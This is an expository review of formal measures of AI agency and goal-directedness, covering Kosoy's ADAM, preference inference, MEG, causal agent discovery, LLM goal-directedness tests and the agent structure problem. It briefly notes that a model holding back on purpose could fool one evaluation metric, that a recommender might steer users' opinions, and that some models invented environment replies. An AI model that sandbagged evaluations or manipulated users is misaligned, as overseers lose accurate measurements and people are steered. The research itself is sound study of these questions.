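Kosoy intended the penalty on the prior to exclude dogmatic priors, but it seems too small to do so. Leike and Hutter's prior doesn't rule anything out. If it puts 99% of its weight on the punishing environment and 1% on ζ₀, the penalty is at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, however complicated the policy is. A policy that is just a long table of arbitrary moves could then get a high score.

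### A game player, a thermostat and a copycat

Suppose that a doubling of running time costs 10 bits, and that memory is free. The system is a trained network that plays a board game well. Two short programs could play at least as well:

| Policy | Program | Training | Choosing a move | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every line of play to the end | 600 bits | none | 2¹⁰⁰ steps, 1,000 bits | 1,600 bits |
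| Train a network and use it | 800 bits | 2⁴⁰ steps, 400 bits | 2²⁰ steps, 200 bits | 1,400 bits |

A table with a good reply to every position would be far longer, so we can take 1,400 bits as the complexity of the simplest equally good policy. The utility function has to encode the rules and what counts as a win. Suppose this takes a 300-bit program and 2¹⁰ steps, for a total of 400 bits, and a prior under which this game is likely adds another 100 bits. The score is 1,400 − 500 = 900 bits.

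A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20. Its policy might take 60 bits to describe, and a utility function that rewards readings near 20 might take 50, which gives a score of 10. No utility function could raise the score above 60, because the thermostat's own 60-bit policy is one of the policies that do at least as well as the thermostat.

The copycat case uses the same game player, but with a utility function that rewards making exactly the moves the network makes. This utility function has to contain the network. Describing it takes, say, 1,410 bits, while the shortest description of a policy that makes those moves takes 1,400.

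| System and proposed goal | Prior and utility function | Cheapest equally good policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game player, winning | 500 | 1,400 | 900 |
| Thermostat, staying near 20 degrees | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Game player, copying its own moves | 1,410 | 1,400 | −10 |

A system's overall score is the score of its best interpretation, so the game player still scores 900. One reader objected that anyone can turn a policy into a reward function with very little added complexity, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the copying goal, which is why that goal gets a low score. A system scores high only if some other goal is far simpler than its policy.

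Complexity doesn't raise the score by itself. A million-bit table that played as well as the network would also score 900, because the 1,400-bit policy would match it too. A weaker player would score less, since simpler policies could match it. Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and prior, the measure is essentially Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimization power", which depends on how small a share of the possibilities is at least as good as the actual one. If someone picked a policy at random, each with probability 2^(−C), the chance of getting one as good as the game player would be roughly 1 in 2¹⁴⁰⁰.

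The two delivery robots from the start would both score close to zero at the depot, because a table with two entries has a very short description. Their scores would be equal, since the measure depends only on the policy and not on how the robot computes it.

### The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure

Kosoy later realized that the definition also works without counting computation. A prior and a utility function can describe a best policy, but there may be no program that carries it out. For example, AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which consists of computable environments but can't itself be computed, so the best policy for that prior may have no program.

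In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she used this idea to define the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The utility function U can be any computable function that assigns each infinite history a value between 0 and 1. M is a universal machine. Each machine has its own version of Solomonoff's prior, so choosing M amounts to choosing a prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes U and M together. The minimum is over all policies π′ with at least as much expected utility as π under M's prior.

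This version counts the whole description of the prior. A machine with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has to contain the policy it enforces, so it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does, and the score is about zero.

The first term has a precedent in Legg and Hutter, who remark that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. A very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. ADAM takes the difficulty of a goal in this sense and subtracts the complexity of stating the goal.

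Kosoy lists four properties that are easy to check:

- AIXI's score is infinite, because no computable policy does as well.
- A computable policy can't score much more than its own complexity, since it does as well as itself. She suggests reading g(π) as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and in some of them nearly every bit contributes.
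- Changing the machine used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant.

The last property is the main improvement on Legg and Hutter's measure. If 300-bit programs can translate between two machines in both directions, switching machines changes each complexity by at most 300 bits and the difference between two complexities by at most 600. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it repeat one action forever has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score on its own machine. Its ADAM score is about zero on any ordinary machine, because a very short program can also repeat one action forever.

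But a constant of 600 bits is larger than many of the scores we might want to compare. The thermostat's 10 bits are meaningless, and even the game player's 900 would be doubtful. The measure is robust only for policies that score far above the constant, and nobody has calculated scores for people or trained networks.

Kosoy defines a variant of ADAM that uses the probability that a random program does as well as π, instead of the length of the shortest program that does. If 1,024 programs of the same length do equally well, the variant's score is 10 bits lower. She doesn't know whether the two scores ever differ by more than a constant. If a machine with n internal states can carry out a policy, the policy's ADAM score is at most roughly proportional to n log n, but she doesn't know whether any policies come close to this limit.

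Kosoy also conjectures, without proof, that agency is hard to produce by chance. If a short program fills in a table of moves using a million coin tosses, the resulting policy will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. But if the conjecture is right, the average agency score of policies produced this way will be at most the length of the program plus a constant. That would show that the measure detects something other than complexity.

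### Whether behaviour determines preferences

If the measure works, the utility function that gives the highest score should be the system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that nobody can infer a person's goal this way without further assumptions. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many different pairs of planner and reward function would produce the same policy.

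Suppose Dana buys a lottery ticket every Friday. She may want money and overestimate her chances, but three other pairs fit equally well:

- Dana wants nothing, and her planner would produce this policy for any reward function.
- Dana wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Dana wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

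Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs need only a few bits more than the policy, which makes them about as simple as any pair can be. If Dana's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, each of these pairs might take 1,000,100.

A reasonable pair also has to specify which of Dana's actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If details like these bring the reasonable pair to 1,200,000 bits, a preference for simplicity will rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that reasonable pairs are more complex. They point out that people disagree about what is rational,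 and that attempts to find a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes have long failed.

Even a complete theory of Dana's biases would leave it unclear what Dana wants. If a planner and a reward function together fit Dana's behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses its input, and the two pairs are almost equally simple. An AI that chose the wrong pair would work against everything Dana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives because they share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

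Kosoy thinks behaviour can be enough. She considers a simpler measure with a fixed prior:

g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The candidates for the system's goal are the utility functions that reach this maximum or come close. All three odd explanations of Dana fail because none gives a score much above zero. If she wants nothing, or wants to avoid doing what she does, every policy does at least as well as hers, including some with almost no complexity. If she wants to do exactly what she does, her utility function is as complex as her policy.

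Kosoy gets this result by not allowing arbitrary planners. She looks for a goal that the agent pursues so well that only complex policies can match it. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so her position is compatible with theirs. They show that simplicity isn't enough, and she adds a second criterion. Whether that criterion is right for people is still an open question.

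The measure could identify the wrong goal when an agent's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a strong chess player never castles because of a bad habit. The goal "win" takes 500 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that wins as often takes 1,400, so this goal scores 900. "Win without castling" takes 510 bits, but the player is better at it relative to other policies, so the simplest policy that matches the player might take 1,450. This goal then scores 940, so a bad habit would be counted as part of the player's goal.

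Kosoy has a general reply to the objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions. Asking whether an AI is aligned only makes sense if people have fairly well-defined values, so anyone who asks has already accepted that they do, at least approximately. Similarly, astronomers talk about the sun's centre of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This argument justifies looking for a person's utility function, but it doesn't show that ADAM would find the right one.

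Kosoy's plan for alignment depends on an AI inferring a person's goal from their policy and pursuing it much better than the person can. She notes that this may be possible only for a narrow range of agency scores. The inference is presumably exact only when the score is infinite, but such a policy is already optimal and can't be improved. With a finite score, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. To address this, she proposes giving the AI an advantage the person lacks, such as more computing power.

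### The uniqueness conjecture

Even a perfect agent might not have a unique goal. Kosoy doesn't expect to find a unique goal for a rock, but she hoped to find one for policies with infinite scores. Some ambiguity is harmless, since a utility function's scale and zero point never affect a choice. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the two are *locally equivalent*, meaning that among histories that share a long enough beginning, one utility function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

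Uncertainty makes this more plausible than it sounds. One reader asked whether squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 would leave the best policy the same, since squaring preserves the ranking of outcomes. The best policy can change, because squaring affects choices between gambles. An agent prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.8 to a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 0, but after squaring it prefers the gamble, because 0.64 is less than 0.7.

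The same reader's next question led to a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the best policy never drives off the bridge. We can set the utility of every history that begins with driving off the bridge to zero. The policy is still optimal, but the old and new utility functions may have nothing in common on those histories. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as she had stated it.

She suggested several repairs, including a requirement that utility depend only on observations and not on actions. A second counterexample shows that this isn't enough. Suppose there are two possible observations, a green light and a red one, and let k be the number of green lights before the first red one. Take the utility functions

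U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k)

Both reward a long run of green lights. With a suitable prior, always pressing the green button is the best policy for both. If the two were locally equivalent, the distance of U₁ from 1 would be a fixed multiple of the distance of U₂ from 1 for all long runs. But the multiple is 1.5^k, which keeps growing:

| Green lights | 1 − U₁ | 1 − U₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
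| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.037 | 3.38 |

This counterexample is limited because always pressing the green button is a very simple policy and so has a low agency score, while Kosoy was mainly interested in policies with infinite scores. The commenter who constructed the counterexample suspected that the problem would also affect those policies, but found it hard to build an example from a policy that no program can compute.

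Other fixes also have problems. One could compare the utility functions only on histories that the policy leads to, but Kosoy notes that this may not be enough for an AI meant to improve on the policy, because the AI would reach histories that the original policy never does. One could also require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, but it is unclear how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

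Kosoy had earlier conjectured something weaker, that if two goals both explain a very intelligent policy, the best policy for one should be nearly optimal for the other. That would be enough for alignment, because an AI could pick either goal without much harm. She came to think that her formal statement of this conjecture was also false, but left open that another version might be true.

### Short programs that optimize well

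ADAM also has a problem with powerful agents. A commenter pointed out that a general method for approximating AIXI can be a short program. The program needs a constant C bits for the method, more bits for the utility function, and a number n that sets how much computation to use. n can be very large and still have a short description. For example, the Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that A(4, 4) has far more digits than anyone could write down, yet specifying k = 4 takes only a few bits.

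With n = A(k, k), the complexity of this policy is about C + K(U) + log₂ k. Subtracting the utility function's complexity, K(U), leaves a small score. The commenter put the limit at about 2C + log₂ k, because another utility function might give a slightly better score than the one the program was written for. If C is 2,000 bits and k is 1,024, the limit is 4,010 bits, however ambitious the goal and however well the program pursues it. The argument isn't a proof, because it assumes that an equally powerful optimizer for a simpler goal would do at least as well at that goal.

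The game player shows the same effect. If running time doesn't count, the shortest program that plays as well as the network is the 600-bit search, and the utility function and prior take 300 and 100 bits. The score falls from 900 to 200, although the system plays exactly as before. A high ADAM score requires behaviour that no short program could match even with an enormous amount of time, which excludes most of what people mean by skill. The commenter thought it would be odd if the measure worked only because of short programs that take more than A(k, k) steps to halt.

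Kosoy replied that she knew about this problem and regarded the unbounded measure as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation, as her first definition did. This is convincing, because the amount of computation required is what makes chess hard for a system that knows the rules. But counting computation again requires choosing how heavily to penalize it. A penalty of 10 bits for each doubling of running time gives different scores from a penalty of 1 bit, and the definition doesn't determine which is right. Kosoy believes that raising the penalty can lower a policy's score by at most a constant, so an agent that counts as very intelligent under a small penalty would still count as very intelligent under a large one.

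### Work since 2023

Kosoy's later review of her agenda listed several advances but no new result about ADAM itself. The most relevant advance was Ali Cataltepe's article on time complexity in "string machines", which she called a rather elegant way to account for running time. Ideally, she would base a realistic measure on a "frugal" universal prior, which takes computing resources into account and could replace Solomonoff's. This depends on research into frugal languages, which had produced some preliminary results, but she described the main problem as still very much open.

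Other researchers have generalized AIXI, which has a fixed reward, so that it can optimize any continuous utility function, and proved that an optimal policy exists for this version. Someone still has to choose the utility function, so the work extends the theory of ideal agents but doesn't show how to recognize an existing agent.

Nobody can calculate ADAM for a real system, because no program can compute description complexity in general. Using a complexity measure that also penalizes computation would remove that obstacle in principle, but evaluating ADAM would still require searching through a vast number of policies and utility functions. Kosoy listed this difficulty of evaluation as an open problem. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* had already set a stricter standard, that it should be possible to test for intelligence with limited computing resources, since natural selection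 produced intelligent animals with limited resources. Kosoy's measure doesn't yet meet this standard, whereas MacDermott and colleagues supply algorithms for computing theirs.

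## Measures of goal-directedness that can be computed

Some researchers give up the generality of Kosoy's measure to get one they can compute, sometimes on a laptop. They choose a small world, a set of variables or a list of possible goals in advance. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

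### A goal-seeker or a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a contest between two hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* takes the actions that best serve some utility function, apart from occasional mistakes. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

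Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

The paper's test world is a maze with four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses each move using only its last move and the contents of the cell straight ahead. An agent knows the whole maze and has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. It makes a best move with some fixed probability, with a uniform prior over that probability.

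Suppose the triangle, already heading right, moves five cells along a corridor, turns up through an opening and reaches the magenta balloon after ten moves. Each move was the single best one for reaching the balloon. Under the device hypothesis, the first move right has a probability of 1/4, since a rule could prescribe any of the four directions. Repetition makes the next four moves right more predictable, with probabilities of 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. But the corridor continues past the opening, so at the turn the device still detects an empty cell ahead, and moving up has a probability of only 1/9. The probability of these six moves is 1/504. The next three moves, up through empty cells, contribute 1/20, and the last move, with the balloon straight ahead, contributes 1/4. Multiplying the three figures gives a D of 1/40,320.

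Under the agent hypothesis, ten best moves in a row have a probability of 1/11. The chance that magenta is the goal is 1/4, so A is at least 1/44. The route is therefore at least 916 times as likely under the agent hypothesis, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is over 99.8%.

The paper reports the negative logarithms of A and D for longer routes. The smaller figure marks the better explanation:

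| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An inefficient route can still look like an agent's if its destination is hard to reach by a simple rule. The method gives the random mover a 92% probability of being a device, but only because device and agent are the only options and rules explain its movement slightly less badly than goals do.

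The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with one fixed goal explained this path worse than a device did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent's figure fell to 30.3, and the observer classified the triangle as an agent.

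They also describe a general version that covers all computable rules and goals and treats shorter descriptions as more likely. Short programs cause the same problem here as in Kosoy's measure. A rule can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. Penalizing devices for running time removes this limit, but agents' planning is then not penalized, and almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on the length of a goal, for example by doubling it. That may work, but the theory gives no reason to double the penalty rather than triple it.

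### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott and colleagues replace the two hypotheses with a continuous scale called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. On this scale, the mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

To find out how well a goal predicts behaviour, one needs a model of how an imperfect agent with that goal would behave. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, the team takes the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. In a world where the agent sees the current state, such a policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is roughly the utility to expect after taking a and then carrying on in the same partly random way. The number β measures competence. At 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. The score of a policy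 π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over π's decisions, E averages over what happens when π acts, π_β is the model policy, and n is the number of actions available. The score therefore measures how much better the model predicts π's decisions than random guessing does. For the mouse, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts a run towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19.

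If nobody knows the goal, the score is the maximum over a class of utility functions. The class must exclude utility functions that depend on the system's own actions, like the one Shah built for his twitching robot. MEG does this by letting utility depend only on target variables the evaluator picks. For the same reason, scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes would mean little.

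MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy scores zero for any goal it can't affect. They also prove that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. This should help evaluators who are worried about long-term plans, because they don't have to wait a week to find evidence of goal-directedness, although they might mistake a means for an end.

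The team tested the score in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and a wind sometimes blows it one square further up than its move would take it. The team enlarged the goal region step by step and scored the best policy for each size. They used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

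| Length of the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls as the goal region grows, because a large region is easy to reach and success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. "Reach these particular squares" predicts its moves better than "reach any goal square", so the method attributes a narrower goal than the one that produced the policy. Kosoy's measure makes a similar error with the chess player who never castles. In the top row, the network found a worse goal than the true one. This can happen because its search guarantees only a lower bound.

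In another experiment the team mixed random moves into a good policy. With 10% random moves, the true goal scored 2.4 and the best goal found scored 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that is right nine times out of ten. This is probably because, under MEG's model, even a clumsy agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to go over the cliff as in any other direction. If so, the score depends heavily on an assumption about how agents err, which is one of the assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said nobody can infer from behaviour.

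MEG also measures a policy's goal-directedness only in the situations the policy reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method which looks only at what a system does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it would be very good at stopping water. The method of Orseau and colleagues also has difficulty with systems that make a single yes-or-no choice, because a goal can't shorten a description that is only one bit long.

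Their alternative is to define an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does qualify, since it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

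In the paper's example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has learned this over many trials.

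A further experiment can test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake or only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it valued its position only for the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such tests on every variable in a causal model and labels the decisions and the goals. They prove that the labels are correct if, among other assumptions, agents always respond optimally to the changes. The algorithm fails when two agents want the same thing, so it treats a robot and the person it is helping as one agent.

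Some systems pass only if we include the process that made them. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. According to the paper, the same is true of reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent and the finished policy usually isn't, because its parameters no longer change. This fits the delivery robot with the two-entry table but fits today's language models less well, since a model with fixed parameters can read that a tool now works differently and change its plan.

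The definition has already helped find a flaw in a safety argument. An earlier paper proposed that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If the effect of recommendations on opinions changed, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

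MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the causal model has these labels. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that the causal approach has an advantage when behaviour in familiar conditions is misleading, as with the robot that learned to seek red doors. Moving the red paint would quickly show what the robot was seeking.

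### Ability and willingness in language models

A poor result can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

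In one task, a model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. A separate test, in which the model estimates the height of a single block, shows how well it can measure. A simulation then adds errors of the same size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that look tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation reaches 17.5 cm and the model's own towers average 17 cm. The model scores (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. If it were worse at measuring and the simulation reached only 17 cm, the same towers would score 1.

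In a second task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers that are as close in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. A final task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

The team tested eight models: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times for each number of blocks. None appeared fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by amounts that could be due to chance. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure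 them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

More skilled models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the same task but scored very high on goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. The models ranked similarly across all four tasks, and the ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

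A long conversation can also degrade a model's work. The team tested this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. A harder problem is that the method assumes models try their best on the small tasks. A model that held back equally on the small and large tasks would score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be faithfully pursuing those goals.

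These models are now old. The team queried them in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks with rewards for the result, which may well have made them more persistent. Current systems may therefore not cut corners in the same way or to the same degree.

In a 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, in a grid world. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When the team removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The team suspects that the model had learned from its training text that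 keys are worth having in games. An evaluator who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would count these moves as noise, although they tended towards the key.

Evidence on somewhat newer models is much weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines 946 written plans from games of Risk, a territory-conquest board game. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini wrote nearly all the plans that mentioned it, so this gap may reflect other differences between the models. A model can also pursue the objective without mentioning it, so the study measures how models describe their plans more than how goal-directed they are.

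### Agency and the choice of frame

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to look at. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable, because a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that each depends on a choice:

- *A boundary.* An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but a person feeling their way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
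- *Being the source of its actions.* Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables are in it. Kenton and colleagues say so of their own method.
- *A goal.* Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting can count as having that setting as its goal. Some further principle has to rule such goals out.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way. It counts as adaptive or not according to which changes in behaviour matter.

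Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, without formally defining a frame or proving the claim. They call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow from their examples. A frame in which a stone wants to reach the ground predicts the stone's path worse than physics does, so there can be good reasons to prefer one frame to another. They suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by probing a model's internal states.

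The weaker claim, that every measure needs a frame, holds for all the measures so far:

| Measure | Boundary and variables | Candidate goals | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | The triangle's moves, and what a device can see | Four balloons | Equal starting odds, how agents err |
| MEG | Decisions and target variables | One given goal, or a class of functions of the targets | How agents err |
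| Causal test | All the variables in the model | Variables in the model | Which variables are mechanisms |
| Ability and willingness | The model's replies in a set environment | The goal in the prompt | How to divide the task |
| Kosoy's ADAM | Actions and observations | All computable utility functions | The universal machine |

Kosoy's measure depends least on the evaluator's choices. It needs no list of goals, and changing the universal machine changes a score by at most a constant. For a policy with a high enough score, this is a good answer to the objection that the choice of goals is arbitrary. The same answer probably applies to some choices of variables. If a thermostat reports in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a short program can translate every policy and goal, so the score should hardly change.

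No constant limits how much the score can change when we move the boundary between the system and its environment, because the part we move into the environment can be as complex as we like. Suppose the board-game network from the earlier example gives each legal move a number, and a last step picks the move with the highest number. With the boundary around the whole system, the score was 900 bits. If we draw the boundary around the last step alone, the rest of the network becomes part of the environment, and the policy is "pick the highest number". That policy might take 50 bits to describe, and a policy can't score much more than its own complexity, so the score falls to about 50 bits or less.

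An evaluator could respond by trying many boundaries and reporting the highest score, just as MEG takes the maximum over utility functions. This seems reasonable for safety, since a system that looks strongly goal-directed within any natural boundary deserves attention. MacDermott and colleagues plan a step in this direction by scoring a network on goals defined over its own hidden states. But a search over boundaries would also find meaningless ones that score well by accident, and the evaluator would need a way to tell these from the parts of a real agent.

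## When agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

Measures of agency can identify behaviour that looks goal-directed, but most don't identify the parts that produce it. A selection theorem could show that such behaviour requires certain parts. The *agent structure problem* is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal parts, such as a world model and a search over plans. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes the claim that this implication usually holds as a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet stated the claim precisely enough to prove or refute it.

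### From Garrabrant's question to Wentworth's

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that an architecture might count as agent-like if it has a world model and a goal, and searches for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He allowed for this architecture to be in the system itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the system to our attention.

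This helps with the digger wasp Sphex, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp doesn't seem to search for anything, but evolution did, and Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution. But the claim risks becoming almost empty. If "world model" means anything that carries information about the world, and "search" means any process that yields information about outcomes, then practically everything that reliably achieves a result has both somewhere in its past.

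Wentworth's stricter version, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), concerns systems that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He wants to prove that such a system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of some well-motivated weaker claim.

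Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. This part doesn't have to work by listing every action and checking its consequences. The rest of the system must interact with it only by handing it problems and receiving plans. The world model must be similarly self-contained. It takes in observations and answers queries from the search, though Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like.

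A proof that a system acts *as if* it had these parts doesn't meet Wentworth's standard, so the coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem don't count. *Some summaries of agent foundations work* makes the same distinction, noting that coherence theorems usually concern behaviour, while asking what selection favours makes it natural to ask about structure. The newer world-model theorems also fall short, because they show that a model can be recovered from a policy but not that any part of the system is that model.

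Wentworth also requires a disproof to work in every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a proof can use any one of them. He would not accept an argument that the claim fails for arbitrary computer programs, because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. This standard is reasonable for a conjecture whose terms are still vague, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. When Alex Flint asked whether a single counterexample would be enough, Wentworth said it could be, but he wouldn't be surprised if it only showed that the problem statement was missing something.

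### A table with 10²⁰ rows

The obvious counterexample is a bigger version of the delivery robot with the two-entry table. Suppose a robot plans its moves over 20 steps. At each step it receives one of 10 possible observations and then chooses among four actions. An engineer runs it on every possible sequence of observations and records its moves in a table. A second robot that looks up its moves in this table behaves exactly like the planner for all 20 steps without planning anything.

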